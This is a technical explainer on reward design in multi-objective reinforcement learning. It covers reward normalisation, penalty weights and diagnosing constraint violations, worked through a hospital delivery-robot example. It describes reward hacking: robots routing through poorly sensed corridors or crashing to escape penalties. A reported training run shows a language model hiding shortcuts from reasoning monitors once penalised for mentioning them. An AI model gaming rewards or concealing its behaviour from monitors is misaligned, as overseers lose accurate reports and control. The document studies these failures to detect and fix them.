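Whether summing distorts a weight depends on what the weight is meant to represent. Olaleye, Meribe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that a weight on the raw rewards needs no correction. If a designer decides that one unsafe answer cancels one correct answer, summing keeps that exchange rate in every group. They prove that GDPO instead divides each reward's weight by that reward's spread on each prompt. In the eight-answer example, one safety violation then cancels 1.5 correct answers when one answer is unsafe, and exactly one when four are. Normalising each reward separately keeps the weights consistent on the standardised scale, but the exchange rate in points varies from prompt to prompt.

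Dividing summed rewards by the spread of the sum scales every term equally, so it cancels out when comparing any two terms in the same group. The division only affects how much the whole group counts compared with other groups. This limits one complaint by Girgis and colleagues, that raising one penalty under summed rewards changes the relative weight of all the other terms.

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) keep the summed reward and its weights and change only this divisor, replacing it with a number that depends on how strongly the rewards correlate but not on their scales. They trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards and measured the share of programs that passed every test, averaged over four benchmarks. For the largest model, the share was 51.5% with their method, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. At the three smaller sizes, GDPO and GRPO differed by at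 most 0.2 percentage points, and the new method was ahead of both. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to separating rewards might therefore come from changing the balance between prompts.

Correlation causes a different problem when the rewards are normalised separately. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. Anything that raises both rewards counts twice in the sum. A formula from Olaleye and colleagues gives the sum a covariance of 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 with correctness and 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3 with format. The designer wanted correctness to matter twice as much as format, but the sum covaries with both almost equally.

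Olaleye and colleagues removed the correlation between the rewards before applying the weights, a step called whitening. On a tool-calling task with three rewards, their method earned a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs. But its accuracy on new problems was no better, at 43.8% against GDPO's 44.6%, and with four rewards it was about three percentage points lower than GDPO's. Their method also normalised over the whole batch instead of each group, so the training gains may not come from whitening.

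Whitening can even reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted a and b, the smaller weight effectively becomes negative if the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics test where only correct answers could earn the format reward, the two rewards were nearly identical at first. During training, accuracy kept rising but the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, as the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

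Their results also weaken the case for GDPO. On new problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO with three rewards (44.6% against 39.7%), but GRPO matched or slightly exceeded it with two and four. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline with a single gated reward, in which some parts count only if a condition is met. One of the four ran out of memory and another was unstable or crashed, so those failures may be due more to the software than to the method.

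### Good scores still offset violations

Normalising each reward separately doesn't stop a good score on one from making up for a violation on another. Suppose only one of eight answers is correct, and four are unsafe, including the correct one. With equal weights, the correct answer gets 2.47 for correctness and −0.94 for safety. The sum is positive, so training makes this unsafe answer more likely. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises this objection to GDPO for AI caregivers, where a high enough task score can outweigh a safety violation.

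Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average of the normalised rewards with a soft minimum, which gives the most weight to an answer's worst score:

A = −(1/k) · ln(average of e^(−kZ))

Here Z is each normalised reward, and k sets how strongly the lowest reward dominates. If an answer has normalised rewards of 2 and −2, their average is 0, but their soft minimum with k = 1 is −1.33.

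The models were trained on medical questions with between 5 and 17 criteria each, and every training run was repeated five times. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO, which normalises each criterion separately, averaged 0.192 on a medical benchmark at its peak and 0.022 at the end of training. Summing the criteria gave 0.213 and 0.035, so separate normalisation had no advantage here. The soft minimum gave 0.214 and 0.152, so it helped mainly by preventing much of the late decline. However, it can amplify errors if the lowest score comes from an unreliable judge. It also sets no explicit limit, so a designer who needs a specific safety level still has to check whether the model reaches it.

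Another option is to make one reward conditional on another. *What Broke & Why* recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did with length. Ye and colleagues give a caption its style reward only if its length is close enough to that of a reference caption. For a firm limit, a designer could go further and withhold the correctness reward from any answer that breaks it. A violating answer could then never score higher than a compliant one, but if every answer in a group broke the limit, all would score zero and the model would learn nothing from that group.

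## How policies avoid a penalty without meeting the requirement

Even when a penalty has exactly the weight the designer intended, it depends only on the measured cost. That cost falls when the robot commits fewer violations, but it can fall by the same amount if the robot does less work, the shift ends sooner, or the instruments miss more violations.

Under policy B, the delivery robot meets its energy limit but drives past people at full speed, losing 5 points for each recorded pass. The table shows four hypothetical ways to cut the recorded passes to 0.1.

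| Change | Deliveries | Actual passes | Recorded passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Slows down near people | 19 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18.5 |
| Makes a quarter of the trips | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Ends the shift after a quarter of the time | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Uses corridors where the sensor misses three passes in four | 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 19.5 |

All four changes cut the penalty from 2 points to 0.5, but the designer intended only slowing down. The score counts lost deliveries, so this robot gains nothing by working less. It scores highest by using the corridors where the sensor works badly, because it still makes every delivery. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely whatever the reason for the score, so the robot can learn to do this without any intention to deceive.

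### When stopping is the best choice

Working less pays once the penalties outweigh the task reward. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 point and takes 50 steps, and the robot loses c points per step for the time it takes. It succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt also takes 50 steps. Attempting the delivery is then worth

p − 50c

while ending the episode at once is worth 0. With c = 0.01, a robot that always succeeds expects 0.5 points and should carry on. A beginner with p = 0.4 expects −0.1, so it does best to stop. Discounting makes stopping more attractive, because the costs start immediately and the reward comes at the end. With γ = 0.99, even the robot that always succeeds should stop if c is above about 0.0155, compared with 0.02 without discounting.

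How the robot stops depends on what the penalty measures. A parked robot uses almost no energy and passes nobody, so parking avoids penalties on energy and close passes. It still loses points for time until the episode ends. Designers often end an episode when a robot crashes, so a robot can avoid further time penalties by crashing. If it is expected to lose 2 more points by the end of the shift and the penalty for crashing is 1 point, crashing immediately gives it a higher expected score.

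*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out after ten steps, or move to the third, which ends the episode. If every step earns −1, leaving at once is best because it totals −1 and staying totals −10, but if every step earns +1, staying is best because it totals 10 and leaving totals 1. Adding 2 points to every step reverses the best choice only because the episodes can differ in length.

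*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports this effect in agents that learned their rewards from demonstrations. On a task called GoToDoor, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded less often than agents with the paper's "neutral" rewards. On two other tasks, where only success ended an episode early, negative rewards worked slightly better than neutral ones. A time penalty is therefore safer when the agent can end an episode early only by completing the task.

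### Penalties that shrink during a violation

Some training methods deliberately cut off future reward when a policy breaks a limit. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that ordinary penalties can work against this. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions under lunar gravity. At each step, a number δ between 0 and 1 grows with the size of the worst violation, and the robot receives

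(1 − δ) × (task reward − λψ)

where ψ is a quantity the designer wants to discourage, such as power, and λ is its weight. All later rewards shrink by the same factor, as if the episode had ended with probability δ.

A violation therefore reduces the penalty for power along with the task reward. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 1.5 for power, a total of −0.5. If the robot also breaks a torque limit and δ is 0.25, the total improves to −0.375. At δ = 1, it improves to 0, and the robot also avoids all later losses. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that the motions that use the most power tend to break torque and speed limits, so the power penalty weakens for the motions it should discourage.

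The shrinking factor makes violations attractive only if the robot expects to lose points from that step onwards, so it doesn't always create the incentive towards violations that the paper describes. If the power penalty were 0.4, for example, the step would be worth 0.6 without a violation and 0.45 with δ = 0.25. Ending an episode early is likewise worthwhile only if the robot expects to lose points from then on.

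The proposed remedy is to make every reward term non-negative. Instead of losing points for power, the robot earns a bonus of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. The bonus is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as power rises. With ψ = 1.5 and μ = 1, the bonus is about 0.22, which brings the total reward for the step to 1.22. A violation with δ = 0.25 lowers that total to 0.92, and one with δ = 1 lowers it to 0. At δ = 1, the robot still has no reason to limit power on that step, but breaking the limit now loses it reward instead of letting it escape a penalty. The experiments compared policies trained under different sets of limits and did not test the effect of making rewards non-negative, so the case for that change rests on this algebra.

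Non-negative rewards can cause the opposite problem. In the 2020 study of learned rewards, agents that received only positive rewards failed to learn any of the tasks, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. A delivery robot that earned up to 1 point per step for low power would likewise earn more by standing still if each delivery ended the episode. The lunar robot, by contrast, can keep earning rewards after it reaches its target, because the target stays fixed for the ten-second episode.

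### Crashes that cost too little

A policy can also accept the penalty. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined published rewards that researchers had used to train simulated self-driving cars. For nine of these rewards, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

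It's easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores 0. Raising the penalty above 5 makes this crash score less than parking, but unsafe driving can still score more. With a penalty of P points, driving scores more than parking whenever the car averages more than P kilometres between crashes. If the penalty is 100, a car that crashes every 150 kilometres still scores more by driving.

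Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards and compared it with estimates of human crash rates. Even the most cautious reward favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they say nobody should judge it by real-world standards. The comparison shows what the rewards permitted, not how the trained cars drove. A car that could reach its destination without crashing would usually have scored higher still.

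A realistic crash penalty can teach an untrained driving policy to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept this, and argue that staying parked is the correct choice for a car that isn't yet safe enough to drive. Keeping the penalty low so that the policy will practise driving would leave it too low once the policy is trained. They recommend starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to the true value as the policy improves.

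The way researchers chose their weights may help explain the results. Knox and colleagues learned how the rewards in eight of the papers were designed, and all eight had been adjusted by trial and error until the policy behaved satisfactorily. That process finds a weight that makes training work, which can be far from the weight that reflects how bad a crash is. These rewards are no longer recent, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that research on autonomous driving paid too little attention to reward design.

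### When the record improves and the behaviour doesn't

A penalty can also reduce recorded violations without reducing actual ones. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning.

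The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

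As a rough estimate, if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Mentioned shortcuts would therefore have fallen by only about 10%, compared with the 61% drop in related terms.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are an imperfect measure. But Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

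The difficulty applies to any imperfect record of violations:

recorded violations = actual violations × share recorded

If a robot's recorded close passes fall from 0.4 to 0.1 per shift, the robot may be making fewer of them, or its sensor may be missing more. The designer can't tell which from the record alone. Before training, the designer may have good reason to think that the sensor detects a stable share of close passes. But once the penalty depends on the record, training favours anything that lowers that share, so earlier evidence that the record was accurate may no longer apply.

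### Gaming or an honest trade

People tend to call all of these failures reward hacking, but they need different repairs. Skalse and colleagues provide a formal test. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the expected return under the reward used in training and J₂ is the expected return under the true reward.

The robot that uses the corridors with poor sensing meets this condition. It scores 19.5 and the robot that slows down scores 18.5, but counting actual passes would give them 18 and 18.5. A badly chosen energy weight meets it too. With a weight of 0.5, a robot that uses 12 units of energy scores 18.2, while one that stays at 10 scores 18. If the hospital would trade energy above the limit at 0.7 deliveries per unit, the first robot's true score is 17.8.

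The definition therefore covers both gaming and honest trades at the wrong weight. It is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over all policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Even a weight of 0.69 instead of 0.7 makes the rewards hackable, because the robot could use one more unit of energy to gain 0.695 deliveries, which would raise one reward and lower the other. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

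Seven of the driving rewards rank a crash above staying parked, so they are hackable if the true reward ranks parking higher. Yet Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, perhaps because trial and error had removed them. They also object that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

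The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) accounts for how bad the result is. It compares the trained policy with a reference policy under which the training reward and the true reward are correlated. The training reward is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic example, the training reward is average speed, and the trained policy earns less true reward than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

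Suppose the hospital's previous robot met both limits and made 15 deliveries, and the new robot uses 12 units of energy. If energy is a preference worth 0.7 deliveries per unit, the new robot's true score is 17.8, which is above 15, so this isn't hacking under the later definition. If the energy limit is a requirement and a shift that exceeds it is worth nothing, the new robot is worse than the previous one and the reward is hackable. The hospital should have decided before training whether the limit was a preference or a requirement.

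Neither definition is enough to determine what to repair. It also helps to ask whether a better weight would remove the problem. Raising the energy weight from 0.5 to 0.7 brings the robot back to 10 units, so the robot was really trading energy use against reward, and the weight was too low. With a penalty of w points for each recorded close pass, the robot that slows down scores 19 − 0.1w and the one that uses the poorly sensed corridors scores 20 − 0.1w, so the second robot is a point ahead at every weight. Only a better sensor, or a rule about which corridors to use, would change the ranking.

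### What an explicit limit would change

An explicit limit deals most directly with penalties that are too low. If a car may crash at most once per million kilometres, extra progress can't make up for more crashes. This works only if the training method enforces the limit. In the lunar study, breaking a "soft" limit cuts off future reward with a probability of at most 25%. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues warn that the best policy will generally still break such limits when the gain exceeds the expected loss. Breaking a "hard" limit, for example by falling over, always cuts off all future reward.

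Even after the change, training may settle on parking the robot, because a parked robot satisfies both of the hospital's limits. This can happen even if a working robot could satisfy them too. Roy and colleagues address this by adding a success constraint, which makes completing the task a requirement just as the limits are. For example, the hospital could require at least 15 deliveries per shift, which a parked robot would fail to meet. If no policy can meet all the constraints, the designer has to decide which one to relax.

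A policy can also meet a limit on a total just by ending early. A robot that makes 0.4 close passes in a full shift could meet the limit of 0.01 by stopping after a fortieth of the shift. A limit per delivery would rule this out, since stopping early doesn't change close passes per delivery. But once a robot is within a limit on its total energy, the limit gives it no reason to stop sooner, whereas a penalty on every unit of energy still gives it one.

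A limit doesn't protect against bad measurement. If the logs record only a quarter of close passes, a robot with 0.01 recorded passes per shift actually makes 0.04, four times what the hospital allows. A training method that raises the penalty until the recorded rate meets the limit may even push the robot harder towards the corridors where the sensor fails. The hospital's video checks can reveal the missed passes, as long as they cover those corridors and nobody uses their results in training. A limit on how often a model mentions shortcuts would have had the same flaw as Google's accidental penalty.

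## Finding out which limit is broken, when and why

When a policy breaks a limit, it helps to check the existing policy before changing a weight and training again. These checks take little effort, while a new training run changes the behaviour that needs explaining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the environment before tuning any settings, and checking the logs of rewards and actions before changing the algorithm.

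### Record each cost on its own

Engineers should record each cost in its own units, before applying any weight. If someone later changes the weight, a record of 0.4 close passes still means the same thing, but a record of 2 penalty points doesn't. For each cost, the engineers need the average, the share of shifts over the limit and the worst shift. They also need to know at which step each shift crossed the limit and in what situation, such as the ward, the hour and the load.

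*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes such a log for a language model that answers questions by searching. The log records the total reward, each term of the reward, the full answer, every search, and flags for answers that ran out of space or that the software couldn't read. It also records the version of the reward code, so that old scores can still be interpreted after the code changes. Verma suggests keeping every evaluation episode and a sample of the training episodes if the log grows too large.

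The model's reward added a score for correctness to four scores for behaviour, such as basing answers on the retrieved text and not repeating searches. At step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but exact matches with the right answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The separate scores showed that the model was earning points for good behaviour, with about 88% for use of the retrieved text and about one search per question.

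A simple filter can pick out the episodes to read first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a short program for network controllers that flags any high-reward episode with excessive delay, excessive packet loss or a safety violation. For the delivery robot, the same filter would list high-scoring shifts that used more than 10 units of energy or included a close pass. These shifts matter most because training tends to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

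Reading episodes can also change the fix. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes another search agent, found that many over-long episodes came from repetitive, unproductive searching rather than from faults in the environment, so it penalised that behaviour instead of excluding every over-long episode from training.

To find out when a violation first appeared, engineers can test checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI agents that searched training runs for the start of reward hacking. In three successful cases, the agent sampled checkpoints from the whole run, found two between which the behaviour changed, and narrowed the interval. In a fourth, it checked only the first and last checkpoints, which can show that hacking exists but not when it began. The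 successful cases involved shortcuts that left visible traces in the text, so subtler ones may be harder to date. Sampling the whole run first also makes sense for limit violations, because they can rise and fall several times during training.

Automatic alarms also need checking. Wang and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the reward when a detector reports a problem, and they tested the system with one detector removed at a time. Removing the reward-hacking detector raised success on one task from 71% to 100%, probably because false alarms had been triggering harmful rewrites. Removing the detector for weak guidance lowered success on another task from 93% to 64%. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the results are a good reason to have someone read the flagged episodes before changing the reward.

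### Bounding the rate of a rare violation

A cost that never appears in the records may still exceed its limit. If each shift has a probability p of containing a close pass, and shifts are independent, the probability that n shifts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a rate of 1%, this gives the 300 clean shifts mentioned earlier. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the hospital would need about 460 clean shifts.

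The engineers should fix the number of shifts in advance, because if they restart the count after every close pass, almost any robot will eventually produce 300 clean shifts in a row. To support the same 1% bound, they need about 475 shifts in total if they allow one shift with a close pass, and about 630 if they allow two.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also considers how thorough the detection was. If the logs record only a quarter of close passes, 300 clean shifts bound the true rate at about 4%, and the hospital needs about 1,200 to bring the bound down to 1%. The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 60 of the 300 shifts were at night, the bound for night shifts is 5% if the logs are complete.

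The rule of three bounds the share of shifts with a close pass, but the hospital limits the average number of close passes. The bound applies to the average only if close passes rarely come in bursts.

### Which term drove a decision

The records show what the robot did, and a critic split by reward term shows what the learner expected. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give each term c its own forecast Q_c, and the forecasts add up to the usual total. After the robot takes action a in state s, receives r_c and arrives in state s′, training moves Q_c(s, a) towards

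r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total forecast in s′. Every term must use the same a⁺. In an older method called HRA, each term assumes its own favourite next action. For the delivery robot, the energy forecast would assume that the robot parks while the delivery forecast assumes that it rushes, so their sum would describe a robot that can't exist. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, in problems small enough for a table of values, the shared-action version learns the correct forecast for each term.

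To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, they subtract the forecasts term by term:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose the robot is about to enter a ward and the critic makes these forecasts, in points, for the rest of the shift:

| Term | Full speed | Slow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Energy penalty | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Close-pass penalty | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
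| Total | 7.3 | 6.7 | +0.6 |

An ordinary critic would show only the totals, 7.3 and 6.7. The split critic shows that the robot chooses full speed because the predicted gain from one more delivery outweighs the predicted increase in close passes. For rewards with many terms, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set contains only deliveries, whose advantage of 1.0 exceeds the total disadvantage of 0.4.

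They tried this on the spacecraft-landing task. Two agents landed safely, but their decisions depended almost entirely on shaping terms, such as speed and distance from the landing pad, and hardly at all on the crash penalty. An agent trained with HRA learned to crash. Its forecasts showed that it left the engine off to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Some of its penalty forecasts were also large and positive, which is impossible because a penalty can only subtract points. The researchers traced this error to the optimiser, whose early mistakes grew as training reused them. An ordinary critic would probably have hidden the error in the total.

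Split forecasts help people only if they notice what the forecasts show. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people without AI training to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. Participants saw bars for each term's forecast, maps of what the agent was attending to, both, or neither. People who saw the bars described the agent's decision-making better on average than those who didn't, although only the group with both bars and maps clearly beat the group with neither. The agent also wrongly expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. Only eight people pointed out this fault, and all eight had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars did not mention it.

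*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also reports that reward decomposition helped people judge what agents preferred in two environments. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six studies that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation.

### Using the split critic to repair training

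MacGlashan and colleagues extended the method to actor-critic algorithms with continuous actions, such as setting a speed. They also measure each term's *influence* on a decision:

influence of term i = λ · ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total forecast without term i, ∇ₐ is the direction in which changing the action raises the forecast fastest, and λ is a step size. The formula measures how much the policy's next adjustment would change if term i were removed. A large term can have no influence. For example, if the forecast energy penalty is 3 points at any speed, it doesn't affect how the policy adjusts the robot's speed.

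In the landing task, most forecasts matched what the agent actually received, but the forecast for the landing bonus was wrong at the end of the episode. The simulator gave the bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's input stayed constant during the delay, so it didn't show how soon the bonus would come. Adding the time since the craft stopped moving to the input made the forecasts much more accurate.

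MacGlashan and colleagues also studied a two-legged robot that had to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the forecast for forward movement was close to zero. The robot had learned to stand still. Gradually raising the weight on the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1 gave the robot time to learn to walk and sped up learning. They acknowledge that the agents in both tasks eventually learned good policies without these repairs, so the examples show how to diagnose a fault more than they show a gain in final performance.

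Learning several forecasts is harder than learning one. Across eight environments, a straightforward version of the method did significantly worse than the original algorithm and matched it only after two corrections. The forecasts also describe only the current policy, so they can't predict what the robot will do after retraining with a new weight. They may also be wrong, so engineers should compare them with the recorded costs. GRPO has no critic to split, so its users have only the recorded scores for each term.

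A single forecast for the rest of the shift doesn't show when close passes will happen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) instead forecast an action's outcomes at each future step. For the delivery robot, this could show that close passes are expected ten minutes after it chooses a route, which would point to the choice of route, as well as the speed on the ward, as a possible cause.

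### When only the whole episode has a label

Sometimes nobody measures the cost at each step. A ward manager might review a shift and say only that the robot's driving was unacceptable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, train a model to work out which steps led to such verdicts, without telling it the cost or the limit. The model gives each step t a factor p_t between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

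P(no violation in the episode) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

A factor near 1 means the step adds little evidence of a violation. Training adjusts the factors until the products match people's verdicts. Each step's cost is then −ln p_t, and these costs add up over the episode.

Suppose a shift has four parts with factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.99. Their product is about 0.10, so the shift is probably unacceptable according to the model. The negative logarithms of the factors are about 0.01, 0.02, 2.30 and 0.01, so the third part accounts for nearly all of the low score.

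Low and colleagues also use these costs to train a policy. To make at least 90% of episodes acceptable, they limit the average total cost to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This limit is cautious because it allows only about 4.5% of shifts to be like the one above, even if all the others cost nothing, while the target allows 10% to be unacceptable.

In tests on 12 simulated control tasks with a hidden limit of 25 on total cost, the method's average cost was below the limit on every task. A simpler model that had to estimate the cost and the limit directly achieved this on five. These are averages over eight training runs, and some are so close to 25 that individual runs probably exceeded it. The estimated costs tended to peak near the step where the true total crossed the limit.

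However, the main tests gave the model a label every 20 steps, or every five in the shorter tasks, showing whether a violation had occurred so far in the episode. With only one label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, the average cost met the limit on two of four tasks and was 26.6 and 50.8 on the other two. The hospital should therefore ask for a few verdicts during a shift if it can.

The method assumes that a violation can't be undone. This holds for a close pass, but not for a limit on net energy use if the robot can recharge before the end of the shift. The method also needs reasonably consistent labels. When the researchers reversed 5% of the labels at random, one of four tasks went over the limit, and with 20% reversed, three did. In a small study with human labels, they switched off the task reward and trained a simulated half-cheetah only to stay upright. The method succeeded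 in 67% of test episodes, compared with 50% for an earlier method that learns from feedback. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because there were only three training runs and their results differed widely.

Knowing exactly when a violation occurred doesn't explain why it occurred. If a robot wastes energy all morning and crosses its energy limit at three o'clock, a peak at three o'clock shows when the total became unacceptable but doesn't identify the earlier driving that wasted the energy.

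### Causes that look the same in the return

Once the engineers know which limit the policy breaks and when, they can test possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The weight is below the shadow price | Raise that weight alone and retrain | The cost falls to its limit and the task reward drops |
| No policy can meet all the limits | Require a minimum number of deliveries and train only to reduce the costs | At least one cost stays above its limit in every run |
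| The learner never picked up the requirement | Score a more compliant policy under the same reward | It scores higher than the trained policy |
| The measure misses the requirement | Check early and late checkpoints with an independent measure | The two measures disagree by a similar amount throughout training |
| Conditions have changed | Replay the unchanged policy in the old and new conditions | It breaks the limit only in the new ones |
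| The policy is gaming the reward | Check checkpoints with an independent measure, then close the suspected loophole | The disagreement grows during training, and the score falls when the loophole closes |

The tests that need no new training should come first. Finding a single policy that meets every limit shows that the limits don't conflict, whereas failing to find one may only mean that training went badly. The test needs a minimum number of deliveries because a parked robot would otherwise pass.

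A failure to learn the requirement can look the same as a weight that is too low. In building control, the fixed-penalty learner left rooms uncomfortable although its weight was well above the shadow price. A bug can also produce the same symptoms as any cause in the table. An audit in *LocusRL* (2026), a study of agents in competitive games, found that logged training values were inconsistent with the project's declared update rule. The researchers then ran a separate experiment with a different update. They also reversed the sign of a shaping term. Learning changed strongly, which showed that the learner responded to the term, but with its original sign the term did no better than rewarding only the final result.

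A test can also rule a cause out. After the scores in Verma's search agent diverged, its answers grew until they hit the maximum length, and training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggested that the length limit was not the root cause. In another experiment, though, the agent was failing questions that needed several searches because the turn limit was too low for it to finish. Allowing four turns raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points.

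Tests that involve retraining need enough runs to separate the effect from chance. Verma uses the standard formula

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where n is the number of runs per setting, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 5 percentage points, a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per setting and a 2-point difference takes about 99. Large effects are much cheaper to confirm. If the robot's energy use varies by 1 unit between runs, one or two runs per weight should reveal a drop from 14 units to 10, but a drop of half a unit would take about 63.

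### Diagnosing policies A and B

Policies A, B and C all score 18, and policy C meets both limits, so the limits don't conflict.

Suppose the engineers run policy A for 300 shifts. It uses between 13 and 15 units of energy on every shift, whichever wards it visits, and makes no close passes. Because the excess is so steady, the policy seems to be using the extra energy to make more deliveries. The engineers then cap the robot's speed at several levels, without retraining it, and calculate the score at each level with the current energy weight of 0.5 and with a higher one.

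| Energy used | Deliveries | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| 13 | 19.65 | 18.15 | 17.25 |
| 12 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| 11 | 18.65 | 18.15 | 17.85 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

At the current weight, the robot would score more by using 12 units than by following Policy A, so training has not found the best policy for this reward. The weight is also too low, because 12 units still breaks the limit. At a weight of 0.8, stopping at 10 units scores highest, but the engineers still have to retrain the robot to find out whether it will learn to stop there.

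Policy B makes 120 close passes in 300 shifts, all of them on the children's ward. Slowing down near people would raise its score to 18.5, so the penalty is already heavy enough to make slowing down worthwhile, and something else must be preventing the robot from learning to do it. Suppose the records show that the close passes happen in two half-hour periods when the playroom empties, while the critic's close-pass forecast is the same all day. The robot's input contains no clock, so it can't anticipate the crowd. Raising the penalty weight before checking the records might have taught the robot to avoid the ward altogether.

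Adding a clock may reduce the robot's close passes to 0.1 per shift, but that is still ten times the limit. With 19 deliveries and a weight of w, this behaviour scores 19 − 0.1w. Policy C scores 18, so it scores higher only if w is above 10, twice the current weight. The engineers therefore need to change both the input and the weight, and testing each change separately will show what it does.

### What to report about a trained policy

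A report should let the people responsible for each limit judge compliance without knowing how the reward works. It should also separate tested causes from suspected ones. A report on policy A might contain the following entries, in which the test details are invented.

| Item | Entry for policy A |
|---|---|
| Version | Policy A, with the reward code and both weights on file |
| Requirements | At most 10 units of energy in every shift, and an average of at most 0.01 close passes per shift |
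| Test | 300 shifts, a number fixed in advance, of which 60 were at night |
| Energy | Average 14 units, worst shift 15, over the limit in all 300 shifts |
| Close passes | None recorded; 95% upper bound of 0.01 per shift overall and 0.05 at night, assuming no bursts |
| Detection | Speed and distance logs; video of 30 shifts showed no missed passes |
| Tested causes | Speed caps show that the energy weight is too low and that training missed a higher-scoring policy |
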